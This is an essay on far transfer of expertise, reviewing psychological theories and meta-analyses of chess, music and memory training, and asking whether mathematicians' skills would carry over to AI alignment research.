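# Far transfer of expertise, and whether mathematical brilliance predicts skill at AI alignment

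## What far transfer is, and how it differs from general ability

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on how well a person does another. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) give the examples that knowing how to drive a car helps people learn to drive a truck, and that knowing mathematics helps students learn physics. They add that transfer can also be harmful, as when people carry the word order of their native language into a new one. Transfer is called near when the two tasks are closely related and far when they are only loosely related. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether far transfer happens at all. Detterman (1993), a sceptic, held that transfer explains little about intelligence, thinking or education.

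Suppose that a chess champion, or a mathematician with a major prize, takes up a new field and does well in it. Why?

### Three explanations

Years of calculating variations or constructing proofs may have taught habits that also work elsewhere, in which case the success is an example of transfer.

The champion's success in the new field may instead reflect general mental ability. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or the mental rotation of shapes. General mental ability is what these tests measure in common. If so, the champion would have done about as well in the new field without having learned chess.

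Another explanation may be selection, meaning differences between groups that existed before any training because of who entered or stayed. Perhaps only mathematicians with a knack for the new field moved into it, and those who failed there went back. In that case the successes are real, but we can't infer from them how a randomly chosen mathematician would do.

The explanations can all be true at once, and the facts people usually cite tend to fit all of them. Chess masters and expert musicians appear to be more intelligent on average than the general population. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that some researchers have concluded from this that chess and music lessons improve children's minds. But the same pattern would appear if bright children took to chess more readily, or if weaker players gave it up. A correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1 that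 describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, doesn't show why chess skill and test scores are related.

To establish transfer, researchers need an experiment in which they randomly assign people to the training or to a comparison group, so that the groups start out alike in ability and interest, and then test both on the second task. They usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those are differences of 3 and 12 points.

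The results of a training study depend heavily on what the comparison group does. An active control group gets another engaging activity, so that novelty and expectation affect both groups alike. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, set a strict standard: the substitute activity must be mentally demanding, participants must believe that it will help them, and it should differ from the real training only in the component being tested. They fault one laboratory for often having its control group fill in biographical questionnaires. In studies that train working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds), they estimate the placebo effect at 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations at most, so a poorly designed study can find a "small" effect even when the training does nothing.

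To test the ability explanation, researchers measure general mental ability and then compare, say, mathematicians with equally able people who never studied mathematics. If the mathematicians' advantage in the new field disappears, ability was enough to explain it. If some advantage remains, it may come from the training, or from traits the matching did not capture, such as persistence or curiosity. Testing the selection explanation requires a complete list, such as everyone who won a given prize or everyone who entered a programme, including those who left or did badly. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to study mathematics for twenty years, so the evidence about mathematicians has to come mostly from matched comparisons and long follow-ups, which are weaker proof of cause than an experiment.

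### How far is far?

Gobet and Sala give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer. They concede that the definition is qualitative but find most cases easy to decide. Perkins and Salomon regard near and far as intuitive notions, with no strict measure of closeness. They see no sharp line even between transfer and ordinary learning, because any later use of a skill differs a little in time or place from the lesson.

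The best-known attempt to bring order to this is a taxonomy by the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, published in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). They blamed the long dispute on a failure to specify what kind of distance each study covered, and proposed nine dimensions. Three describe the content of the transfer: the learned skill, ranging from a fixed procedure to a general principle; the change in performance, such as greater speed or a better approach; and the demands on memory, since using a skill when told to is easier than realising unprompted that it applies. The other six describe how far the new setting is from the old one in knowledge domain, place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (the form the task takes, such as speech or writing).

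*Transfer*, a review article for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same and only a few weeks have passed, but the place has changed from classroom to family gathering, the purpose from doing coursework to predicting a real child's eye color, and the modality from exam questions to conversation. The transfer is therefore near on some dimensions and far on others.

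Transfer from chess to school mathematics and transfer from number theory to alignment can be placed on the same scales. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of the work is mathematical, and some is experimental, where researchers train a system, measure its behaviour and change the training. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument and definition, and can't readily be checked by experiment or proof. For example, a researcher who asks what it would mean for a system to accept correction must first decide what would count as accepting it.

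| Dimension | Chess lessons to school mathematics | Number theory to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Far: tactics and endgames, then fractions and word problems | Far for most topics, nearer where the work is itself mathematical |
| Place | Near, if the lessons share a classroom | Fairly near: one research office, then another |
| Time | Near: weeks or months | Far: much of the training may lie years back |
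| Purpose | Far: winning a game, then schoolwork | Intermediate: research in both, but the second has a practical aim |
| Social setting | Fairly near: facing one opponent, then working alone | Varies: alone or with a few co-authors, then often in a team |
| Modality | Far: board and pieces, then text and symbols | Fairly near: written proofs, then written arguments and sometimes code |

These placings are rough, and several could reasonably shift by a step. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* treats the chess case as a clear example of far transfer, which fits the knowledge row. The mathematician's move to alignment is arguably nearer than the chess case in purpose and modality, but farther in time. As for content, a fixed procedure is unlikely to transfer in either case, but a general habit might, such as looking for the opponent's best reply before moving,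 or trying a definition on an extreme case. Memory demands are high in both cases because nobody points out that the old habit applies.

Distance is harder to judge than the table suggests. The biology review compares two experiments on whether quizzing students helps them transfer what they have read. In one, students applied facts about bat wings to the design of aircraft. In the other, students failed to transfer what they had learned about one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review classes the bats and aircraft as relatively near and the two textbook concepts as much farther apart. Someone who had not seen the results might well have ranked them the other way round, and if researchers assign distances after seeing the results, those distances cannot explain them. It also matters whose sense of similarity researchers use. The Learning Scientists'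 *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, a post about a 2026 study, reports that learners transfer better as their thinking becomes more like an expert's, especially when experts have drawn up the categories.

Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala do combine studies of several kinds of training programme, such as memory exercises, video games and music lessons, because they think data should settle whether the kinds differ in their effects. They report that far transfer is about zero. On Barnett and Ceci's view, it would be a mistake to extend this result to a decade of research mathematics, which differs from those programmes on nearly every dimension.

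### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

For a mathematician who moves into alignment, whether a problem comes with a clear test of success could matter more than any of the nine dimensions, none of which covers it. A problem is well-defined if the starting point, the permitted moves and the test of success are all fixed beforehand, and ill-defined if the solver has to work out the goal, the moves or the test along the way.

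In the 1960s, the psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of ill-defined problems. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) describes his 1965 book as an introduction to the new science of cognition for readers who did not program. The book includes a long discussion of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. At first, the composer had decided almost nothing except that the piece must be a fugue, and even that requirement was not fully specified, so the remaining constraints arose during the work.

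Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took up the subject under the names "well structured" and "ill structured". Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between.
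3. The solver can represent the possible moves, including illegal ones that are worth considering.
4. Any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem fits into the representation.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the results of those actions accurately.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon argued that even finding a proof in formal logic can be an ill-defined problem, although a machine can check the answer. A person searching for a proof may reason about the logical system from outside it, or borrow an idea from the proof of another theorem. If such resources can turn up partway through, the problem lacks the fourth mark of a well-defined problem. Ingenuity, he wrote, generally requires violating that condition. On this reading, research mathematicians do ill-defined work every day,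 but their problems still have the first mark, because other mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, however strange the route to it.

An architect who designs an original house starts with no definite test for a good house and no list of all the possible materials and shapes. Simon explains that the architect manages anyway by breaking the work into parts. The house is divided into floor plan and structure, and the structure into support, roofing and utilities. The utilities include a heating system, for which the architect can look up the temperatures and the heat loss. Each part soon becomes a well-structured problem, but the whole stays ill structured, and the parts may conflict.

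Simon suggested that there are hardly any well-structured problems in the world, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized. He saw merit in the claim that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he and his colleague Allen Newell had rejected the extreme version of this claim, that structuring is the only real problem solving. They argued that if it were, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult.

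The implications for transfer are unclear. Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought that solving the latter required no new kind of process. He was writing about computer programs, but if the point holds for people, a good mathematician already has the processes that conceptual work requires. Yet the architect in his example structures the problem by drawing on professional knowledge, including a sense of which order of work keeps the parts from interfering with one another. A number theorist new to a field would have the processes but lack the equivalent knowledge of that field.

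### Prediction and training

Suppose that medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, did better alignment research than other people, entirely because of abilities they had before they saw their first olympiad problem. Recruiters for an alignment team should still give weight to the medal, but a course of olympiad problems would not make its students better at alignment research.

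The reverse can happen too. A course in writing precise definitions might improve every student by the same amount. The course would be well worth teaching, but it would not help a recruiter choose among applicants who had all taken it.

The recruiter therefore needs a prediction that holds among the people who actually apply. A correlation found in the general population can shrink when every applicant is already very able, which statisticians call range restriction. The medal should also improve on the prediction the recruiter could make from a short trial task alone. The course designer needs evidence of transfer, which requires comparing people who took the course with similar people who did not. Gobet and Sala remark that if correlations were enough, it would be unclear why anyone should spend time and money on a control group. Evidence that chess lessons do nothing for school mathematics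 gives a recruiter very little help in deciding whether to interview a chess champion.

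## Theories of why skills stay in their domain or carry over

Teachers long took far transfer for granted. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, the mind has general faculties such as attention, memory and reasoning, and demanding subjects strengthen them as exercise strengthens a muscle. On this view, Latin and geometry were worth studying even for pupils who would never use them. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) traces the idea back to Plato's *Republic*. If the doctrine is right, twenty years of mathematics should make a person better at reasoning about anything.

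### Identical elements

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested the doctrine on tasks so similar that transfer should have been easy. They asked people to estimate the areas of various shapes, then had them practise on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, telling them the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, the participants took the original test again. All but one improved less on shapes unlike the practice rectangles than on shapes like them.

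Even skill at judging the areas of rectangles seemed to consist of separate abilities. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. The paper put the odds at 7 to 1 that at least some of the large jumps in this person's results were real, and it ruled out chance as the cause of such jumps in four of the six series of judgments it examined. It concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two have identical elements. An element could be a remembered standard ("this triangle is about as big as that rectangle") or a habit, such as adding a little because one tends to guess low.

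The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Because people often do better on a test the second time, the lack of a comparison group would have exaggerated transfer. The paper denied only that improvement in one task usually brings *equal* improvement in another, which leaves room for partial transfer. It also conceded that training might not raise a person's ability in a second task but still help the person improve at it faster. The experiment did not test this possibility, which became a central issue many decades later.

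An early reply came from the psychologist Charles Judd in 1908. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes his experiment, in which schoolboys threw darts at an underwater target that was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. Judd explained this principle, refraction, to half of the boys beforehand. At first the explanation made no significant difference. When he changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle did better because they understood how to adjust their aim, while the others had only learned where to aim at the first depth.

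A defender of identical elements could answer that the principle of refraction is an element common to both depths. But then the theory needs a way to identify the elements in advance. *Transfer*, a National Research Council chapter on training (not the biology review of the same title), points out that the reasoning is circular if researchers first observe transfer and then infer which elements must have produced it. In the chapter's example of how appearances can mislead, English–German bilinguals said one sentence twelve times in one language, getting faster each time, and then said it in the other. They were just as fast in the second language, although it required entirely different mouth movements. The likely reason is that they had been practising the thought, while their pronunciation was already fluent in both languages.

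### Chunks: the case of chess

Research on chess produced a much more detailed account of what an expert has learned. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but the moves they consider are better. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, explained both facts by chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one unit. In their rough account, a player sees the same small groupings, such as a castled king behind its pawns, over years of play and study, and stores them in long-term memory. When looking at a new position, the player recognises several of these groupings, at about two seconds each. Short-term memory holds only about five items, in masters as in everyone else, but each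 item can be a label for a whole chunk, so five chunks of four or five pieces cover twenty or more pieces. The recognised patterns also bring good moves to mind, so the master begins calculating from a better list of candidate moves.

Chase and Simon tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After seeing a middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. If masters had better memories in general, they should have done better on the random boards too. The master was not remembering whole games either. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions, but recalled these hardly better than the other five (83 against 79 percent of pieces).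 The researchers used pauses of two seconds or more between placements to infer where one chunk, or group of pieces remembered together, ended and the next began.

The 1973 study tested only three players, and its result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage is small. A player with a chess rating 400 Elo points higher recalls about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon argue that this supports the chunking account, because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even among scattered pieces, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific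 random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same advantage in other domains, including music and programming. Expertise and recall of scrambled material correlated at 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

The patterns that chess masters learn are too specific to be of use outside chess, for example with a contract or a proof. A master is usually estimated to have about 50,000 of these patterns, called chunks, in memory. Masters recall a position less well when it is shown in mirror image, which suggests that each chunk includes the particular squares on which the pieces stand. Mathematicians presumably have their own store of familiar forms of equation, standard constructions and the kinds of argument that tend to work on them. This knowledge is useful wherever those forms appear, which may include physics or economics.

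### Counting shared rules

Singley and Anderson (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, answered the charge of circularity by specifying the elements before measuring transfer. Their elements are production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as "*if* the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its beginning, *then* press a certain key." A skill is a set of these rules, and transfer from one skill to another depends on how many of the second skill's rules the learner already has.

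An invented example shows how the calculation works. Say that an old text editor takes 40 rules to operate and a new one takes 50, and that 30 rules are common to both. Somebody who knows the old editor already has 30 of the 50 rules, or 60 percent. If each rule takes six minutes to learn, the new editor takes 300 minutes from scratch but only 120 for this person. In the opposite direction the saving is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, so transfer between the same two skills need not be symmetrical. A better estimate also weights each rule by how often the task calls for it:

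predicted transfer = (total uses of the shared rules) ÷ (total uses of all rules in the new task)

If the work uses each shared rule three times as often as each new one, the prediction rises to 90 ÷ 110, or about 82 percent. Two skills with no rules in common should show no transfer.

In Singley and Anderson (1985), *The transfer of text-editing skill*, people who had never used a computer learned one or two line editors, which change text one line at a time through typed commands, and then a screen editor. They needed less time and fewer keystrokes for the screen editor than people without the earlier training. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a similar model successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in whether the verb or the noun of a command came first. The model was less accurate for the larger change from line editors to a screen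 editor. According to Taatgen, it predicted 33 percent transfer, but the actual figure was 62 percent.

Taatgen's remedy is to make the elements smaller. A production rule usually does several things at once and includes details specific to its task. Taatgen breaks it down into steps that only move or compare single pieces of information, whatever their content. Practice combines these steps into larger units, some of which also work in other tasks. The revised model matches the text-editor data better and allows transfer between tasks that look nothing alike. Taatgen wanted it to explain reports that memory training raises scores on reasoning tests, but he notes that several attempts to replicate the best-known result had failed. The circularity may also return, since any two tasks will have something in common if the elements are small enough. The theory avoids this only where it predicts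 an amount of transfer in advance.

Anderson (1995), in *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages*, reviewed five years of studies in which students learned two of the languages LISP, Prolog and Pascal, one after the other. Knowing the first language gave them little or no advantage in time or errors when they wrote code in the second. They read the instructions for the second language much faster, but only the passages about concepts that both languages use, such as variables and lists. Anderson argues that this happens because people apply practised rules quickly but only in narrow circumstances, while facts and concepts they can put into words are slower to use but carry over more easily.

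Similarly, when experienced programmers who knew two languages solved a problem in one and then again in the other, they saved time on planning but not on coding. But they also tended to reuse the method that had been best in the first language, even when a different one suited the second language better.

### Weak and strong methods

Someone facing a problem without any relevant rules or chunks must use weak methods, which apply to almost any problem because they assume little about it. Newell and Simon built one of these methods into the General Problem Solver, a computer program of the late 1950s. The program compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and chose a move to reduce it. If it could not yet make that move, making the move possible became a new, smaller goal. The same procedure could work on a logic proof or a puzzle about crossing a river, but without knowledge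 of the domain it would try many useless moves. Strong methods use such knowledge and can remove the need to search, as when a doctor recognises a rash.

Anderson (1985) described learning as a passage from weak methods to strong ones. Beginners apply general procedures to the facts they have been told, and practice turns the successful solutions into rules specific to the domain. The National Research Council chapter describes an experiment by Logan and Klapp in which people checked sums such as A + 2 = C by counting through the alphabet. Each extra step added about 486 milliseconds at first, but only 45 after twelve sessions of nearly 500 sums each, because participants had come to remember the answers. When the experimenters changed the letters, the time per step rose nearly to where it had started, which showed that practice had scarcely improved the participants' ability to count through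 the alphabet.

On this account, as people get better at something, a larger share of their skill becomes specific to it. Taatgen cites an experiment on reasoning by analogy in which transfer between types of problem shrank as participants practised. Only the weak methods carry over to other domains, and Anderson had assumed that these are innate, which would mean that everyone has them, not only mathematicians. They also require a goal to compare with the present state, and an ill-defined problem may lack one.

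The division into weak and strong methods is too coarse for mathematics. Mathematicians try a claim on an extreme case, look for a counterexample, or ask which assumptions an argument depends on. These habits take more training than searching for differences does, but they are far less specific than a chess opening. It is unclear from the theories whether these habits work outside mathematics.

### Knowledge that people have but do not use

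A skill may not carry over between two tasks that share an element if the person never notices what they share. The standard demonstration uses a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

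In the experiments of Gick and Holyoak (1980), *Analogical Problem Solving*, people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off explosives, so the general divides the army into small groups and has them converge on the fortress. The solution is the same, but the subject could hardly be more different. Pedone and colleagues (2001) sum up the results of this line of work:

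| Condition | People who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | About 10% |
| Story, no hint | About 30% |
| Story, then a hint to use it | About 80% |

The last figure includes the roughly 50 percent who succeeded only after the hint. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives a range of 75 to 92 percent. So of every 100 people who read the story, about 20 benefited from it unprompted, and about 50 more knew what they needed but did not think of it until the hint. A few of those 50 might have succeeded only because they had a second try. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain the reasoning behind the design. People must both notice the analogy and apply it before the hint, but only have to apply it afterwards.

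The philosopher Whitehead called such unused learning "inert knowledge", and Schwartz uses the phrase for the same problem among school pupils in *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*. Making the knowledge less inert is surprisingly hard. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) had little success when they asked people to summarise the story, told them its principle or added a diagram. They had more success when they gave people two stories and let them work out what the stories had in common. Stating a principle had worked for Judd's dart throwers, but he explained refraction to boys who were about to throw darts into water, so they did not have to notice for themselves that the principle applied.

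People can also transfer an idea without noticing. Taatgen describes a study by Day and Goldstone (2011) in which participants controlled a ball swinging between two elastic bands and then had to stabilise the population of a city. The tasks had the same underlying dynamics, and practice with the ball helped with the city task. According to Day and Goldstone, the participants made no explicit analogy but reused parts of their mental picture of the ball.

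### Replies: adaptive experts and faster learners

The theories so far may describe only one kind of expert. The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why the procedures work and can change them or invent new ones. In a talk on transfer, Schwartz plots the two on a chart of efficiency against innovation. He places adaptive experts as "presumably high on both", which is more a definition and a hope than a finding. Research mathematicians seem to be good candidates for adaptive expertise, since the profession rewards new methods. But inventing methods in mathematics is also a practised skill, and someone who is adaptive within one field may not be adaptive when moving to another.

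In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz criticize how transfer is usually tested. Most experiments give people a new problem without access to books or colleagues, or any chance to try something and revise it, which the paper calls "sequestered problem solving." Outside the laboratory, people who meet an unfamiliar problem go and learn about it, so a fairer test would provide resources for learning and measure how well people use them. Bransford and Schwartz call this ability "preparation for future learning." Schwartz's talk illustrates it with Harvard students and high-school students who are asked what causes the seasons. Both groups may answer poorly on the spot, but the Harvard students would probably do far better if both groups had a day to look into it.

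The objection is strong against the radiation experiments, where people had one or two attempts and no new information. It is much weaker against the text-editor studies, which did measure how much faster people learned the second editor. The example of the seasons can't separate training from selection, because Harvard admits students who learn fast, and they might well have pulled ahead without attending any classes there. Only random assignment could settle this, as with any other claim of transfer.

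Anderson's programming students come close to what Bransford and Schwartz described. A coding test would have shown no benefit, yet the students learned the new material faster. The benefit was limited to concepts that both languages used, as Thorndike would have expected. Training may also make people better learners in general, but this result does not show it.

### What follows for a mathematician in an unsettled field

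Conceptual alignment research is a field in which people still disagree about the basic terms. The theories differ on what years of mathematics would add for somebody entering such a field:

| Theory | What carries over | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal discipline | A stronger power of reasoning | An advantage from the first day, on every kind of question |
| Identical elements, shared rules | Rules that the new work also uses | An advantage where the work turns into proof or calculation, little elsewhere |
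| Chunking | Patterns, if they recur | Almost no advantage until the newcomer has built up new patterns |
| Weak methods | General search, which others have too | No advantage over other able newcomers |
| Analogical transfer | Particular ideas, if the person notices that they fit | Occasional important contributions, with many missed chances |
| Adaptive expertise | The habit of understanding and changing methods | A large advantage for some mathematicians and none for others |
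| Preparation for future learning | Faster learning | Little advantage at first, more after some months |

The lack of settled concepts changes some of these predictions. Chunking theory normally implies that newcomers are far behind experts, but they have less to catch up on if a field is so young that nobody has a large store of reliable patterns. Learning quickly helps less when there is little established material to learn and, as a later section discusses, little feedback. Analogies are also harder to use. In the laboratory, the hint came from an experimenter who knew that the story contained the answer, but in an unsettled field nobody knows which analogy does. The programmers who reused an unsuitable method suggest that a mathematician may make a similar mistake by replacing a vague question with a precise one that familiar tools can handle.

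General mental ability could produce several of the same results without any transfer, so a test of these predictions has to compare the mathematicians with equally able newcomers to alignment from fields such as law or biology, and follow both groups for a year or more. If the mathematicians did better from the first day on all kinds of question, that would favour formal discipline. If they pulled ahead only gradually, preparation for future learning would be the better explanation. If they did better only in the formal parts of the work, the better explanation would be shared rules.

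## Training experiments: chess, music, memory training and programming

To find out whether chess lessons improve children's mathematics, researchers give a group of children a mathematics test, teach chess to some of them for a few weeks or months while the others do something else, and then test everyone again. Children improve anyway as they get older and become used to the test, so what counts is how much more the chess players gained:

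effect size = (gain of the trained group − gain of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the first test

If the chess players gain five points, the others gain three, and the first scores have a standard deviation of ten, the effect size is 0.2.

A chess trial can easily overstate the benefit of chess if the control group is passive, meaning that it continues with ordinary lessons. The measured benefit then includes the effect of excitement about a new activity.

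Most trials are also small. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, put the median at about 20 people per group. With groups that small, a simple comparison is statistically significant, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, only if the observed difference is at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If the real effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the trials that happen to overestimate it look like successes and get published, while many of the others do not, which is known as publication bias. A trial would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and hardly any have been that large.

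A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces the role of chance, but the other problems remain. If every trial of chess lessons has a passive control group, the average will precisely measure the combined effect of chess and excitement without separating the two.

### Chess lessons

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy, and it was larger in studies with more hours of teaching. An effect of 0.38 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 65th, a large gain for one lesson a week. But only one study had an active control group, and the effect in that study was 0.10.

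For the 2019 analysis, Sala and colleagues dropped 18 of the 24 studies, mostly because they relied on questionnaires, didn't test pupils beforehand, or let pupils choose whether to learn chess. They added three others and recalculated every effect. The average effect fell to 0.13, even with the passive control groups still included.

*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two experiments in which Sala and Gobet supplied the missing comparison. In one, 233 Italian pupils aged about eight learned chess, learned checkers, or had ordinary lessons only. Each game took up 25 hours, and instructors from the national federations taught it. The pupils answered six mathematics problems before and after:

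| Group | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| Checkers | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary lessons | 1.41 | 1.87 |

By the formula above, the chess pupils did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the checkers pupils, so there is no sign of a benefit from chess. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and the chess pupils had started with the highest scores, which tend to fall back towards the average on a second test.

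In the other experiment, which had 52 pupils, one class learned chess, one learned the board game Go, and one kept its normal timetable. The same instructor taught both games, and this time the lessons replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. Adjusted for scores on the first test, the class with the normal timetable averaged 2.60 correct answers, the chess class 2.30 and the Go class 1.63. The difference between the chess class and the normal class was not reliable. A supporter of chess could point out that the chess pupils missed those hours of mathematics and science without falling clearly behind.

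Neither experiment is strong on its own. Sala and Gobet assigned classes by convenience in the first experiment. They assigned them at random in the second, but with only one class per activity, so a good teacher or a few disruptive pupils could have produced the same differences. A six-question test is also too coarse to detect a small benefit.

A much larger trial took place in England in the 2013/14 school year, with 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten in 100 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* describes 30 hours of chess lessons with an experienced player, in place of subjects such as music or physical education. The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Chess in schools and community*, shows that the researchers randomly assigned whole schools, so chess pupils and comparison pupils did not share classrooms. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018)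 found no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science.

The comparison schools were passive controls, so any excitement about chess should have helped the chess schools. That would cast doubt on a positive result, but it makes this null result more convincing. However, the pupils took the tests a year after the lessons ended, so a short-lived benefit could have faded. About half of them also scored above 75 percent in mathematics, which left limited room for improvement. Sala and Gobet raised both objections themselves, although the result supports their view.

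### Music and memory training

Working memory training is the most studied kind of cognitive training. If working memory is a component of thinking in general, as researchers in this field assume, enlarging it should help with nearly every mental task. In a typical exercise, the *n*-back task, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item two, three or more places earlier. Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that this kind of practice raised scores on a reasoning test.

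There are enough trials of music and memory training to compare the two kinds of control group. Sala and Gobet did so in 2017 for children and young adolescents:

| Training and outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, near transfer to other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

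The gain on other memory tasks is nearly the same whether or not the control group is active, so an active control group does not automatically make an effect disappear. This weakens the possible objection that active control groups hide real benefits because the substitute activity is good for children too.

Sala and colleagues report that one meta-analysis of adults who practised the *n*-back task found an average gain of 0.24 on reasoning tests, but that a later analysis found no gain in the studies with active control groups.

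Mathematics may be the school subject most likely to benefit from memory training, since children have to hold numbers in mind while they calculate. Before separating the control groups, Sala and Gobet found an average effect of 0.20 on mathematics, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. Education Business' *Improving short-term memory can boost maths skills* describes an English trial of online memory games whose results encouraged its funder to consider a larger one. Even if the benefit is real, mathematics uses the trained skill directly, so the gain would not show that memory training improves thinking in general.

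### Ten averages compared

The 2019 paper by Sala and colleagues is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covers 14 of them, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Four deal with near transfer from memory training to other memory tasks. The other ten, with 233 samples, deal with far transfer from memory training, music, chess, video games and exergames, which combine mental tasks with physical exercise. Every study had to have a control group, a test before training and an objective outcome measure, and could not use people who had chosen the training themselves.

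The average far-transfer effect depends on the treatment of control groups and publication bias:

| | All control groups | Active control groups only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for publication bias | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 would be just under two points on an intelligence test. Either precaution alone removes two-thirds of it, and both together remove all of it. Near transfer shrinks much less with the same precautions, from 0.30 to 0.19.

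The results for the separate kinds of training were:

| Training and participants | Samples | Average, uncorrected | Samples with active controls | Their average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, typical children | 25 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Memory, children with learning disabilities | 18 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Memory, adults | 44 | 0.12 | 27 | −0.01 |
| Memory, older adults | 32 | 0.13 | 16 | 0.01 |
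| Action video games, adults | 32 | 0.08 | 25 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 16 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 10 | 0.04 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Music, children | 36 | 0.19 | 18 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 9 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 11 | 0.15 | 8 | −0.02 |

The data give no reason to think that music works better than video games, or that any one kind of training works better than another. The ten uncorrected averages run from 0.04 to 0.19, but chance alone could explain that spread. If ten people each rolled a fair die 50 times, their averages would differ too. True variance is the spread that remains after subtracting the amount that chance would produce. Chance alone should have produced a variance of about 0.0024 among the uncorrected averages, and the actual variance was 0.0013, so no true variance remains.

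Gobet and Sala use an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter to show how easily chance can mislead. A computer generated 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, all from a single correlation of 0.33, and assigned them at random to large or small organisations. The correlations in the studies ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and were significant in 83 percent of the studies from large organisations but only 50 percent of those from small ones. A reader who didn't know how the data were produced might conclude that the size of the organisation mattered.

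Near transfer, by contrast, did show some real variation. Under the strictest conditions, the average gain on other memory tasks was 0.49 for typical children and 0.14 for adults, and chance explained only about half the spread between the four groups.

Finding no true variance is weaker evidence when there are few trials. The corrected figure for chess is based on three samples. Their average before the correction was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a benefit of 0.2 from chess. When the method finds no true variance, it also adjusts each programme's figure towards the overall average, which changes the chess figure to 0.00. Most of the evidence behind that zero comes from memory training and video games, so the English trial is better evidence about chess.

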